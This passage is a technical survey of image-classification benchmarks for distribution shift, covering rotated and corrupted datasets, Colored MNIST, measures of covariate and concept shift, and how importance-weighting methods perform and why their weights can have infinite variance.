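Benchmark builders usually avoid cropping the corners by padding the image, which means enlarging its frame before rotating it. A 28-pixel image needs a 40-pixel frame to fit at every angle. Filling the new space with the background colour works well for clothing on black, but photographs have no uniform background. Builders can instead fill the space with a mirror image of the nearby pixels, though this may leave a visible seam that rotates with the photograph. It is more reliable to black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the original frame. The circle never includes empty corners, and its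 outline is the same at every angle, but the mask removes 21% of the image.

A benchmark builder can address the marks left by interpolation by rotating larger originals and then shrinking them, or by putting training and test images through the same number of interpolation steps. The builder can check the result by running the whole procedure on images of random noise, which have no upright position. If a classifier can still tell the training set from the test set, it must be using the interpolation marks.

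### When a transformation erases the label

Apart from cropping and slight blurring, a rotation is reversible, so a rotated image keeps nearly all the information in the original. Other transformations destroy information. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in the Absence of Source Data* includes tests on CIFAR-10 images brightened by a factor of up to 1.75. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a factor of 1.75 raises every value above about 145 to the maximum, which erases differences among the brighter parts of the image.

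The method in that paper is designed to undo the transformation before classifying. The paper compares it with an oracle, a classifier trained on images with the same shift as the test images. The method was about as accurate as the oracle on darkened images and at every level of contrast, but less accurate on brightened ones. According to the paper, this is because the method cannot easily restore colour to an overexposed image. The paper adds that extreme overexposure may not preserve labels.

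Strong noise limits the accuracy that any method can reach. Suppose a classifier has to distinguish two equally likely images whose pixel values differ by a total Euclidean distance d, after Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel. The best possible accuracy is Φ(d/(2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 97.7% when σ is a quarter of d, 84.1% when it is half of d, and 69.1% when it equals d. Blur has a similar effect because it merges the fine strokes that distinguish characters, and rounding the pixel values then makes the loss permanent.

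Accuracy can therefore fall because the model copes poorly with the shift or because more of the images become impossible to classify. Comparing the model with an oracle helps to separate these causes. If a model scores 95% on clean images and 60% on noisy ones, and the oracle scores 65% on the noisy ones, most of the model's fall is not a failure to cope with the shift. But the oracle may be imperfect, so its score shows only that at least 65% is achievable. Human accuracy on the same images is another reference point.

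Noise can also change p(y|x) without changing the best answer. In the example with two images, suppose a picture has a 99% probability of being the first image when the noise has standard deviation σ. If the standard deviation is 2σ, the same picture has only a 76% probability of being the first image. The first image is still the best guess, so this change does not reduce accuracy, but a model trained at the lower noise level will be overconfident at the higher one.

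### When colour predicts the label

Whether rotation produces covariate shift also depends on how the angles are assigned. In *Seq-to-Final*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2024) rotated every CIFAR-10 image 30° anticlockwise and classed the change as covariate shift. In another version, which they classed as conditional shift (a change in p(x|y)), they rotated images in some classes clockwise and the others anticlockwise. Every image still kept its label, but the direction of rotation now gave information about the class.

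Colored MNIST, a common test for domain generalization, uses colour in a similar way. The task is to separate digits 0–4 from digits 5–9. Each image has one of two colours, and the colour agrees with the label more often in some domains than in others. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, combined this with rotation in a dataset called Rotated-Colored MNIST. They built it as follows:

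1. Pool all 70,000 MNIST images, and assign digits 0–4 to class 1 and digits 5–9 to class 0.
2. Flip 25% of these labels at random.
3. Rotate all the images in a domain by the same multiple of 45°, with bilinear interpolation.
4. Give each image the colour that matches its label, but switch the colour with a probability p that differs between domains in steps of 0.1.

Rotating a 6 into a 9 doesn't change the label in this dataset because both digits belong to class 0. The colours do change p(y|x), as the next table shows for a clearly written 3. The table's percentages follow from Bayes' rule and the way the dataset is constructed. Colour A matches class 1.

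| Switching probability p | Chance of label 1 in colour A | Chance of label 1 in colour B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 96% |

The same 3 in the same colour most likely has label 1 in one domain and label 0 in another. A classifier that follows the colour is right 90% of the time when p is 0.1 and 10% of the time when p is 0.9. Importance weighting does not help, although the density ratio between these two domains is very mild, at 0.43 for images whose colour agrees with the digit's original class and 2.33 for the rest. Even with perfect weights, the best rule on the training data is still to follow the colour.

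In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the test domain is upright and has p = 0.5, so colour is useless and only shape helps. They increased the number of training domains from 3 to 17 while holding the total number of training images fixed. One method they tested, CORAL, pushes a network to produce features with the same statistics in every domain. Its best version peaked at 71.96% accuracy and fell to 69.38% with 17 domains. The fall was larger when the push towards equal statistics was stronger, reaching 7.91 points. Their own method, which aligns features only within groups of domains, peaked at 75.31% and ended at 73.45%.

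Because a quarter of the labels are randomly flipped, even a classifier that recognises every digit can expect only 75% accuracy on this test. The peak of 75.31% is therefore at the ceiling, and the small excess can come from which labels happened to flip. The later fall is harder to interpret because adding domains introduces new rotations and new colour rules together. Sharpness also varies, because bilinear interpolation blurs the images rotated by 45° but not those rotated by 90°. The design does allow these factors to be separated, since domains that share a rotation differ only in the colour rule. Varying the rotation while keeping p at 0.5 would leave something close to pure covariate shift.

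### Measuring the two kinds of shift

Chen and Xia measure covariate shift and concept shift in a dataset separately. Because some inputs may occur in only one of the two sets, they compare labels at nearby inputs instead of identical ones. They find nearby inputs with optimal transport, which matches the inputs of one set to those of the other so that the average distance between matched inputs is as small as possible. A small extra term, weighted by β, favours spreading each match over several inputs and makes the solution unique. The minimised total is the covariate shift, and the average distance between the labels of matched inputs is the concept shift.

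High-dimensional data complicate the first measurement, because even two samples from the same distribution can lie far apart. To correct for this, Chen and Xia split each sample in half, measure the distance between halves of the same set, and subtract it in squared form from the distance between the sets. They also prove a limit on the test error:

test error ≤ training error + L_h L′ × covariate shift + L × concept shift

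Here L_h limits how fast the classifier's output can change with its input, L limits how fast the loss can change with the true label, and L′ limits how fast the loss can change with the output.

They applied the method to the version of Colored MNIST in which colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time in the three domains, and used the 10% domain for testing. The inputs were the 128 features of a network trained with ERM on the other two domains, rather than pixels. The covariate shift, a distance between features, was about 0.51, and the concept shift, a distance between labels, was between 1.45 and 1.49 depending on β. The two can be compared only after they are multiplied by the constants in the formula.

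If two different labels count as 2 apart, as is usual when each class is coded as a vector of zeros and a single one, the concept shift implies that 72% to 74% of the matched pairs had different labels. The share would be 78% for a network that encoded only colour and 37.5% for one that encoded only shape. The measured share is close to 78%, as one would expect from a network that had learned to rely on colour.

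The comparison also shows that label noise can inflate the estimate. For a network that ignored colour, the true concept shift would be zero, because shape predicts the label equally well in every domain. The estimate would still be 0.75, only because the random label flips make matched pairs disagree. Chen and Xia prove that label noise can only raise the estimate. On artificial data with a true concept shift of 1, they found that the estimate was too high by 0.14 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, and by 1.45 when it had a standard deviation of 2.

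On rotated images, the measure could also report concept shift where p(y|x) has not changed. A network trained on nearly upright digits would probably place a 6 turned by 170° among the 9s, and the measure would correctly detect concept shift. But the same kind of network might place a steeply turned boot nearest to the bags, even though no boot looks identical to a bag. The matched pairs would then have different labels, and the measure would wrongly report concept shift. A low value would therefore be good evidence that a rotation benchmark contains little concept shift, but a high value could also mean that the network handles rotation badly.

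## How well do importance-weighting methods correct the shift?

On the rotation benchmark, the importance-weighting methods that Zhang and colleagues tested avoided between 13% and 26% of the errors that ordinary training made. The methods differ mainly in how they handle very large weights, which are right on average but can make training unstable.

### Plain, flattened and relative weights

Plain importance weighting multiplies each training example's loss by the density ratio r(x). In 2000, Shimodaira proposed flattening the weights by replacing r with r^γ for some γ between 0 and 1. Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 gives plain weighting. Lu and colleagues describe the choice of γ as a trade-off between stability and consistency, where a consistent method reaches the best test classifier as the data grow.

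The effect of flattening on the angles is easy to calculate because they follow Beta distributions. This calculation, like the others below that use angles, assumes that each image reveals its angle. Multiplying the training density by r^γ and rescaling gives another Beta distribution, with parameters a + γ(b−a) and b − γ(b−a). At γ = 0.5 both parameters equal (a+b)/2, so the weighted training angles are centred on 90°, which corrects half of the shift in the mean. At the strongest level, for example, the mean training angle moves from 45° to 90°, while the mean test angle is 135°.

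Relative weights limit the ratio by adding some of the test density to the denominator:

r_α(x) = p_test(x) / [α p_test(x) + (1−α) p_train(x)] = r(x) / [α r(x) + 1 − α]

r_α never exceeds 1/α, however large r becomes. Setting α = 0 gives plain weighting, and α = 1 gives ordinary training. At α = 0.5, the weighted training angles are again symmetric around 90°, but the individual weights are much more even, as the values at level (2, 6) show.

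| Angle | Plain weight r | Flattened, γ = 0.5 | Relative, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.0016 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| 60° | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 90° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 120° | 16 | 4 | 1.88 |
| 150° | 625 | 25 | 1.997 |
| 170° | 83,521 | 289 | 2.000 |

When weights are uneven, a weighted average of 60,000 losses is about as noisy as an unweighted average of fewer losses. That smaller number is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw² for weights w. With exact weights, flattening at 0.5 leaves an effective sample size of 44%, 21% and 9% of the training images at the three levels. Relative weighting at 0.5 leaves 52%, 32% and 18%.

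### Estimating the ratio by least squares

A method that receives only images has to estimate r. Least-squares estimation looks for a function g that makes the average squared error against r as small as possible. Although r is unknown, expanding the square shows that the error can be minimized without it:

E_train[(g − r)²] = E_train[g²] − 2 E_train[g r] + E_train[r²]

Multiplying by r turns a training average into a test average, so E_train[g r] equals E_test[g]. The last term, E_train[r²], does not depend on g and can be dropped. This leaves the average of g² over the training images minus twice the average of g over the unlabelled test images, and neither average requires estimating a density.

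If g is a weighted sum of fixed functions, its coefficients can be found by solving one system of linear equations, and any negative ones are then set to zero. If g is a neural network, it is fitted by gradient descent. For relative weights, the squared error is averaged over a mixture of test and training inputs. Lu and colleagues see an advantage in estimating the relative weight directly, because raising a poor estimate of r to the power γ may not give a good estimate of r^γ.

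### The one-step method

Estimating r and then training a classifier takes two steps, and errors in the first carry over into the second. Zhang and colleagues cite a principle of the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, that with limited information one should avoid solving a more general problem on the way to a specific one. Their one-step method learns the classifier f and the weights g together by minimizing a bound on the test risk. If the loss never exceeds M, then for any function g

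½ R(f)² ≤ ( E_train[g ℓ] )² + M² E_train[(g − r)²]

The proof takes three moves:

1. Split the test risk into two parts, R = E_train[g ℓ] + E_train[(r − g) ℓ].
2. Square both sides. The square of a sum is at most twice the sum of the squares, which accounts for the ½.
3. Apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the part containing r − g. Its square is at most E_train[ℓ²] times E_train[(g − r)²], and E_train[ℓ²] is at most M².

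For the error rate, M is 1. The error rate gives no useful gradient for training, so the weighted loss in the bound uses cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers. Cross-entropy with base-2 logarithms is never smaller than the 0-or-1 error, so the bound still holds.

The two-step approach with least-squares weights minimizes the weight error E_train[(g − r)²] first, and then minimizes the weighted loss with g fixed. The one-step method alternates between them:

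1. Pretrain the weight network to tell training inputs from unlabelled test inputs, and freeze its first two layers.
2. Hold the classifier fixed and train the weight network on the whole bound for 5 passes over the data.
3. Hold the weight network fixed and train the classifier for 10 passes. In each batch of 128 images, set negative weights to zero and scale the rest to add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 20 rounds, which makes 300 passes in total.

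For a shift where the bound is finite, the coupling gives images with high expected loss less weight than the density ratio r(x) would. With the classifier fixed, setting the derivative of the bound to zero gives the best weight for an image as r(x) minus a multiple of its current expected loss. As the training loss approaches zero, this reduction disappears and g approaches r, as in the two-step approach.

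Scaling the weights within each batch also limits each image's influence. One pass contains about 469 batches, so no image can contribute more than about 0.2% of the total weight in a pass, however large its ratio.

### What did the 2020 experiment find?

Zhang and colleagues used five-layer networks, with two convolutional and three fully connected layers, for both the classifier and the weights. They set γ and α to 0.5. They trained the weighted baselines for 100 passes on the weights and 200 on the classifier, the same total as the one-step method. The table gives the mean test accuracy in percent over five trials, with standard deviations in brackets.

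| Dataset and level | ERM | Flattened | Relative | One-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (2, 4) | 81.71 (0.17) | 84.02 (0.18) | 84.12 (0.06) | 85.07 (0.08) |
| Fashion-MNIST (2, 5) | 72.52 (0.54) | 76.68 (0.27) | 77.43 (0.29) | 78.83 (0.20) |
| Fashion-MNIST (2, 6) | 60.10 (0.34) | 65.73 (0.34) | 66.73 (0.55) | 69.23 (0.25) |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST (2, 4) | 77.09 (0.18) | 80.92 (0.32) | 81.17 (0.24) | 82.45 (0.12) |
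| Kuzushiji-MNIST (2, 5) | 65.06 (0.26) | 71.02 (0.50) | 72.16 (0.19) | 74.03 (0.16) |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST (2, 6) | 51.24 (0.30) | 58.78 (0.38) | 60.14 (0.93) | 62.70 (0.55) |

Every weighting method beat ERM in all six rows, and the one-step method did best each time. Its lead over ERM grew with the shift, from 3.4 to 9.1 points on Fashion-MNIST and from 5.4 to 11.5 on Kuzushiji-MNIST. Flattening alone achieved about two thirds of that gain. Relative weights beat flattened ones by 0.1 to 1.4 points, and this gap also widened with the shift. One plausible reason is that relative weights give a larger effective sample.

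Importance weighting fell far short of correcting the shift. Between the mildest and strongest levels, ERM lost 21.6 points on Fashion-MNIST and the one-step method lost 15.8. On Kuzushiji-MNIST at the strongest level, the one-step method still misclassified 37% of the test images.

The table has no row for a classifier trained on labelled images from the test distribution, so it does not show how much of that 37% was avoidable. ERM's score on held-out images at training angles is an easy substitute, because the benchmark is mirror-symmetric and a classifier trained on labelled test-style images should score about as well on images of that kind.

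The comparison also lacks plain weighting, so the one-step method's lead is hard to interpret. The one-step method targets r itself, whereas the flattened and relative weights target a compromise centred on 90°. Its advantage could come from learning the weights and classifier together or from attempting a fuller correction. A two-step baseline with unflattened least-squares weights would separate these explanations, especially if it used the same scaling within batches.

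The baselines might also have done better with other values of γ and α. In their experiments on numerical tables, Zhang and colleagues chose these values by importance-weighted cross-validation, which multiplies each validation error by an estimate of r. On the rotation benchmark, that procedure would have used the same huge weights that flattening is meant to control.

Four of those tables contained natural shifts, such as bicycle rentals from different seasons or patients of different ages. In its better configuration, the one-step method had 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.76 times the error of ERM. Flattening the weights gave errors from 7% below ERM's to 9% above, so its consistent gains on rotated images did not carry over to these tables.

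### Why are plain weights dangerous here?

At the level of angles, the plain weights have infinite variance. To see why, write t for the angle divided by 180°, as before, and consider the k-th moment of the ratio, which is the training average of r^k:

E_train[r^k] = (1 / B(a, b)) ∫ t^(a−1+k(b−a)) (1−t)^(b−1−k(b−a)) dt

Near t = 1, the integral is finite only if the exponent of 1−t is greater than −1, which means that

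k < b / (b−a)

This limit is 2, 5/3 and 3/2 at the three levels. The mean (k = 1) always exists and equals 1. The variance requires k = 2, which equals the limit at the mildest level and exceeds it at the other two, so the variance is infinite at all three.

The infinite variance has practical effects even though any finite training set has a finite spread of weights. At the strongest level, the most steeply rotated of the 60,000 training images is typically at about 160° and has a weight of about 4,200. The weights average 1, so that one image would make up 7% of the expected total weight. More data also helps less than usual. Halving the error of an ordinary average takes four times as much data, but halving the error of the weighted loss takes about 5.7 times as much at the middle level and 8 times at the strongest, provided the classifier still makes mistakes at steep angles.

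Flattening the weights with γ = 0.5 makes their variance finite, because the square of r^0.5 is r, whose average is 1. In general, the variance is finite when γ is below b / (2(b−a)), which is 1, 0.83 and 0.75 at the three levels. Relative weights at α = 0.5 never exceed 2, so their variance is finite for any pair of distributions.

The one-step bound is worse because the term that least-squares estimation drops, E_train[r²], is infinite here. This makes the right-hand side of the bound infinite for any g with finite variance, so the theorem gives no useful limit on the error rate. The objective without that term can still be trained on finite data, as the accuracy table confirms, but it has no minimum over all possible functions g. If g equals r capped at some value, the objective keeps falling as the cap rises. The network's limited capacity and the fixed number of passes determine where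 the weights stop growing.

By contrast, in Zhang and colleagues' illustrative one-dimensional regression problem, the test inputs are more tightly clustered than the training inputs. The ratio there never exceeds about 29, and the dropped term is about 15.

For actual images, the variance is very large but finite. Digital images have finitely many pixels and pixel values, so rotations extremely close to 180° produce identical images and share one finite ratio. If, for illustration, this happened only within 0.01° of 180° and every other angle were recognizable, the average of r² would be about 170 at the mildest level, 1.2 million at the middle level and 27 billion at the strongest. A bound on the error rate is informative only if its right-hand side is below ½, which would require g to match r almost perfectly.

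Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, provide guarantees for regression with unbounded ratios, provided the ratio has a finite moment of some order above 2. The angle ratio fails this condition at all three levels. For mirrored Beta pairs like these, the condition holds only when b is less than 2a, so a milder level such as (2, 3) would satisfy it.

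One method estimates the relative ratio, caps it just below its upper limit, and converts it back to a plain ratio. The cap matters because the conversion magnifies errors. At 150° on the strongest level, with α = 0.5, the relative weight is 1.9968. If the estimate is 0.001 too low or too high, the recovered plain weight is 476 or 910 instead of 625.

### Does weighting still matter in deep networks?

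Even exact, well-behaved weights may have little effect on a large network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained convolutional networks to separate cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other and trained for 1,000 passes over the data. Early in training, heavier weights on dogs led the network to label more test images as dogs. By the end, the weights had no clear relation to the predictions. Networks trained with different weights gave matching predictions about as often as networks trained with the same weights and different random starts.

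A short calculation explains the fading. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can keep lowering the cross-entropy by making its outputs larger. The loss on an image is then roughly e^(−z), where z is the margin by which the right answer wins. A weight w changes this to

w e^(−z) = e^(−(z − log w))

A weight of 625 is therefore equivalent to subtracting 6.4 from the margin, which is a large change when margins are around 5 but a very small one when they are in the hundreds. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formalized this observation in results about gradient descent in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

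The same reasoning suggests remedies. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which limits the margins by discouraging large network parameters, restored part of the effect of importance weighting. So did batch normalization, which rescales signals inside the network. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. They objected that the strength of the correction then depends on the size of the penalty, which has no obvious connection to the shift.

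*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes changing the loss so that it falls as a power of the margin. If the loss is z^(−4), where z is the margin, a weight of 625 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 5, however large the margin is.

These findings seem to conflict with the accuracy table, where weighting helped in every row. Training length may explain some of the difference. With batches of 16, Byrd and Lipton made about 625,000 updates to each network. Zhang and colleagues used batches of 128 and made about 94,000 updates to each classifier, so they may have stopped while the weights still mattered. The comparison is rough because the learning rates and architectures also differed, and because Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes rather than particular kinds of input. Repeating the rotation experiment for many more passes, with accuracy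 recorded throughout, would test whether training length explains the difference.

Vo and Truong (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat-and-dog experiment with weights of up to 128 to 1. The effect of the weighting disappeared after about 230 passes through the training data, or roughly 144,000 updates. They also tested covariate shift by training networks to separate animals from vehicles when the proportions of cats to dogs, or cars to trucks, differed between training and test. The weighted network, the unweighted network and a control without shift all scored about 50.3%.

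That result is no better than guessing, since the two classes are balanced. Vo and Truong attribute it to the variety within each class, but such networks can normally tell cats and dogs from cars and trucks easily. Because even the control failed, the experiment provides no evidence against weighting under covariate shift.

### Can the network's own features give better weights?

Estimating a density ratio over raw pixels is difficult, and a trained network's internal features would make it easier. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) points out that this creates a circular dependency, because training the classifier requires weights and estimating the weights requires features from a trained classifier. Features from a classifier trained without weights are biased towards the training data.

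Dynamic importance weighting re-estimates the weights at every update. For each batch, it computes the current losses on training images and on a few labelled images from the test distribution. It then chooses weights that make the two sets of losses match and uses them to update the network.

Dynamic weighting did very well when training labels were wrong. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels randomly changed, it reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 44.3% for weights estimated from the raw data. Label noise is a favourable case, though, because the best weight for a mislabelled image is close to zero. Unlike a small positive weight, a weight of zero removes the image altogether, so its effect cannot fade during training.

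The results were much closer when the shift was in the class proportions. On Fashion-MNIST, some classes had 100 or 200 times as many training images as others, while the test set was balanced.

| Weights | 100 to 1 | 200 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 83.48 (1.26) | 79.12 (1.18) |
| Dynamic | 84.02 (1.82) | 81.37 (0.95) |
| Exact | 83.29 (1.11) | 80.22 (2.13) |

Exact weights were 0.2 points worse than uniform weights in one case and 1.1 points better in the other, both within the variation between trials. This fits Byrd and Lipton's finding and suggests that a more accurate ratio does not fully explain why dynamic weighting helps when it does. Fang and colleagues did not test covariate shift in these experiments, and their method uses labelled test-style images, which the rotation benchmark does not provide.

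Their 2023 paper deals with test inputs that the training distribution cannot produce. Fang and colleagues use a detector on the network's features to split a small labelled set from the test distribution into images that resemble the training data and images that do not. They use the first group to help set the weights and add the second directly to the training data. In one experiment, the training set had only red digits, while the test set had red, green and blue ones. In another, the training set had two of the five subclasses in each broad CIFAR-100 category, and the test set had all five. This generalized weighting did better than dynamic weighting in most of their comparisons.

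At the strongest rotation level, a typical training set has no images rotated beyond 165°. The 2023 method, generalized weighting, could correct for their absence, but only with labels for some steeply rotated images, which makes the task easier. A researcher who knew that rotation caused the shift could instead train on images rotated to every angle.

Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) use no labelled test data in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*. They learn features from the labelled training data, estimate the density ratio of those features, and train a weighted classifier on the features. If the features keep everything relevant to the label, the feature ratio is the average of the original ratio over all inputs with the same features. The test risk is then unchanged, and the weights vary less for the same reason that the image ratio varies less than the angle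 ratio.

Rotation is an extreme case because features that depended on the type of garment but not its angle would have the same distribution in training and test, so every weight would be 1. Such features are difficult to learn from a training set with very few images at steep angles.

The next table gives the mean accuracy of each of four variants over ten runs. Circle and Moon are artificial datasets, the next three contain tabular medical data, and Office-Caltech contains photographs from four sources, all showing objects.

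| Dataset | No learned features | No weights | Original-input weights | Feature weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 95.70 | 95.21 | 96.40 | 97.02 |
| Moon | 71.72 | 84.82 | 81.55 | 91.08 |
| Blood | 50.62 | 62.99 | 65.98 | 74.42 |
| Breast cancer | 89.06 | 90.63 | 90.63 | 92.19 |
| Haberman | 50.00 | 66.67 | 66.67 | 70.00 |
| Office-Caltech | 36.98 | 66.67 | 67.19 | 68.93 |

The first variant uses weights but no learned features, and the other three use learned features. Weighting in feature space improved on the unweighted variant by 1.6 to 11.4 points. Weights estimated from the original inputs helped on three datasets, made no difference on two and made results worse on Moon. The theory assumes that the ratio has fixed upper and lower limits and that the weights are not flattened. The experiments used flattened weights, so the measured gains do not test the theory directly.

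Pretraining had a much larger effect on the photographs. When Amazon product images were the test set, ordinary training scored 59.2% from a random start and 95.8% from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Feature-space weighting scored 76.6% and 85.9%, so it helped the randomly initialized network but scored well below ordinary training with the pretrained one. With pretraining, it also trailed every competing method on three of the four test sources. Jiao and colleagues conclude that initialization and the choice of sources are key factors in accuracy. The networks in the rotation benchmark were not pretrained, so the gains from weighting there may also shrink for a classifier that starts with better features.

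## How do other transformed-image benchmarks differ in design?

The benchmark with Beta-distributed rotations transforms both training and test images, lets every angle occur in both, and scores methods by accuracy. Some other benchmarks leave the training images unaltered, which rules out importance weighting, and some score how well a system detects a shift or estimates its own uncertainty.

### How the rotation angle is distributed

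Researchers have drawn rotation angles from at least five kinds of distribution.

| Design | Training angles | Test angles | Does training cover the test angles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored Beta | 0° to 180°, mostly below 90° | 0° to 180°, mostly above 90° | Yes, but very thinly near 180° |
| Fixed angles | Five of 0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° and 75° | The sixth | No |
| Uniform band | Upright | 30° to 45° | No |
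| Normal | Upright | Normal, with a chosen mean and spread | No |
| Long tail | 0° to 130° in steps of 10°, mostly 0° to 20° | The same 14 angles, equally often | Yes |

The fixed-angle design, Rotated MNIST, dates to a 2015 domain generalization paper by Ghifary and colleagues. It is now part of DomainBed, the test suite that accompanied *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. According to *HMOE* (2022), DomainBed's version contains 70,000 digits and treats each of the six angles as a separate domain. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* describes the usual procedure. A researcher holds out one domain, trains on the others, and sets aside 20% of each training domain for validation. The researcher then selects the version of the model with the highest average validation accuracy and tests it on the held-out domain. This is repeated for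 every domain, and the results are averaged.

The held-out angle never occurs in training, so no weighting of the training angles can reproduce it. However, handwriting varies in slant, so the training and held-out images differ less than their angles do.

In *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022) trained a small convolutional network on ordinary MNIST and rotated each of the 10,000 test digits by an angle drawn uniformly between 30° and 45°. They chose this range so that the digits would not look like the original data, though many still resemble training images. The experiment uses the plain robustness setting and measures whether the network's uncertainty is highest on the digits it misclassifies.

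A normal distribution has separate settings for the mean and standard deviation of the rotation angle, whereas in the Beta benchmark the spread shrinks as the means move apart. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in the Absence of Source Data* varies them one at a time. A larger spread adds both easier, nearly upright digits and harder, more rotated ones to the test set. With a mean of 30°, raising the standard deviation from 2° to 25° increases the share of test digits within 10° of upright from practically zero to about 16%, and 21% are then rotated by more than 50°.

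The task there is to adapt a trained classifier using only unlabelled test images, so the method has no training inputs from which to estimate a density ratio. It trains a second network to pick, for each image, the correcting transformation that makes the classifier most confident. On rotated digits, this method matched the oracle trained on the same shift at every mean angle tested.

### A long tail of rare angles

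*Adaptive Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Marklund and colleagues, 2020) introduced a rotation benchmark in which every test angle occurs in training, but some are rare. The training set has 7,560 digits at each of 0°, 10° and 20°. The number per angle then falls in steps to 2,160, 648, 324 and finally 108, at 120° and 130°. All 14 angles count equally in the test.

These numbers give a density ratio of 0.31 at the three most common angles and 21.4 at the two rarest. With exact importance weights, the 32,292 training images would have an effective sample size of about 5,700, or 18% of the total. The weights do have an upper limit, unlike those in the Beta benchmark.

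One baseline samples every angle equally often during training, which has the same average effect as weighting by the exact angle ratio. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of three other methods. "Worst angle" is a method's lowest accuracy at any single angle.

| Method | Worst angle | Average |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.3 | 93.6 |
| Equal sampling of angles | 80.2 | 94.8 |
| Recomputed batch normalization | 75.1 | 93.9 |
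| Adaptive risk minimization | 88.7 | 96.7 |

Equal sampling made about 19% fewer errors than ERM on average, which is within the range that importance weighting achieved on the Beta benchmark. Adaptive risk minimization made about 48% fewer. It trains the classifier together with a second network that summarizes a batch of 50 unlabelled images, all at the same angle, and passes the summary to the classifier. The batch can reveal the angle even when a single digit is ambiguous. In the same paper's handwriting example, one character could be a "2" or an "a", and the writer's other characters show which it is.

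That advantage depends on angle labels during training and test images grouped by angle, which the other benchmarks don't provide. When Zhang, Marklund and colleagues replaced the true angle labels with groups found by another network, accuracy at the worst angle fell from 88.7% to 81.7%. Receiving the test images as a batch mattered less, since a version of the method that processed them one at a time came close to its full accuracy within 10 images. The researchers also chose which version of each model to test using validation digits at every angle, including the rare ones, which helped all the methods.

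### Can near-perfect scores still be informative?

On DomainBed's Rotated MNIST, ERM scores almost the same as seven methods designed for domain generalization. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* reports these results as percent accuracy, with models chosen by validation accuracy on the training domains.

| Held-out angle | ERM | Lowest of the eight | Highest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
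| 0° | 95.6 | 95.6 | 96.6 |
| 15° | 99.0 | 98.9 | 99.1 |
| 30° | 98.9 | 98.9 | 99.1 |
| 45° | 99.1 | 98.8 | 99.1 |
| 60° | 99.0 | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| 75° | 96.7 | 95.5 | 96.9 |

Averaged over the six angles, ERM scores 98.05% and the other methods score between 97.8% and 98.1%. If the 70,000 digits are divided evenly, each angle has about 11,700, so a difference of 0.1 points at one angle is about 12 digits, which could result from the choice of test digits alone.

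When the held-out angle is 15°, 30°, 45° or 60°, there are training angles on both sides of it, and every method misclassifies only about 1% of the digits. At 0° and 75°, all the training angles are on one side, and the error rate is three to four times as high. These two angles account for about two thirds of ERM's errors. The benchmark therefore mostly measures interpolation, which ordinary training already handles, and tests extrapolation by only 15° at either end.

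Even at the extreme angles, no method has a consistent lead. MMD, which pushes the features of different domains towards the same distribution, beats ERM by 1.0 points at 0° and trails it by 0.5 at 75°. Near-perfect scores still help researchers find faults, because a new method that reached only 95% at 45° would have either a programming error or a harmful training objective. Researchers could separate good methods by widening the gap between training and test angles, for example by training on 0°, 15° and 30° and testing on 75°.

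As with rotated digits, the scores are close when averaged across DomainBed's seven datasets, and none of the 14 algorithms beat ERM by more than one point. *ERM++* (2023) argues that this baseline could have been stronger, because DomainBed tuned only a few of the factors that matter. It improves ordinary training by changing how the training data is used, which pretrained network to start from and how to limit overfitting.

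### Corrupting only the test images

The best-known corruption benchmarks are ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. They applied 15 corruptions at five levels of severity to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, list the corruptions in four families:

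- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

The original task tests only robustness. Models train on clean images and must not train on the test corruptions. Some photographs from the web contain real fog or blur, but none looks like a photograph with strong artificial noise. The training data therefore doesn't cover the test images, and importance weighting has no similar training images to upweight.

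The standard score for ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error. Write E(s, c) for a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A(s, c) for the error rate of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, on the same images. The corruption error for c is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)]

and the mean corruption error is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions. A value of 100% means that a model does as badly as AlexNet.

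Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the score, but it also makes improvements on easy corruptions count for more. Suppose AlexNet's average error is 60% on brightened images and 90% on noisy ones. A model that cuts its error by 6 points on each lowers its corruption error by 10 points for brightness but only 6.7 for noise. A model can also lower its score by becoming more accurate on all images, including clean ones, so Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a relative version that subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing.

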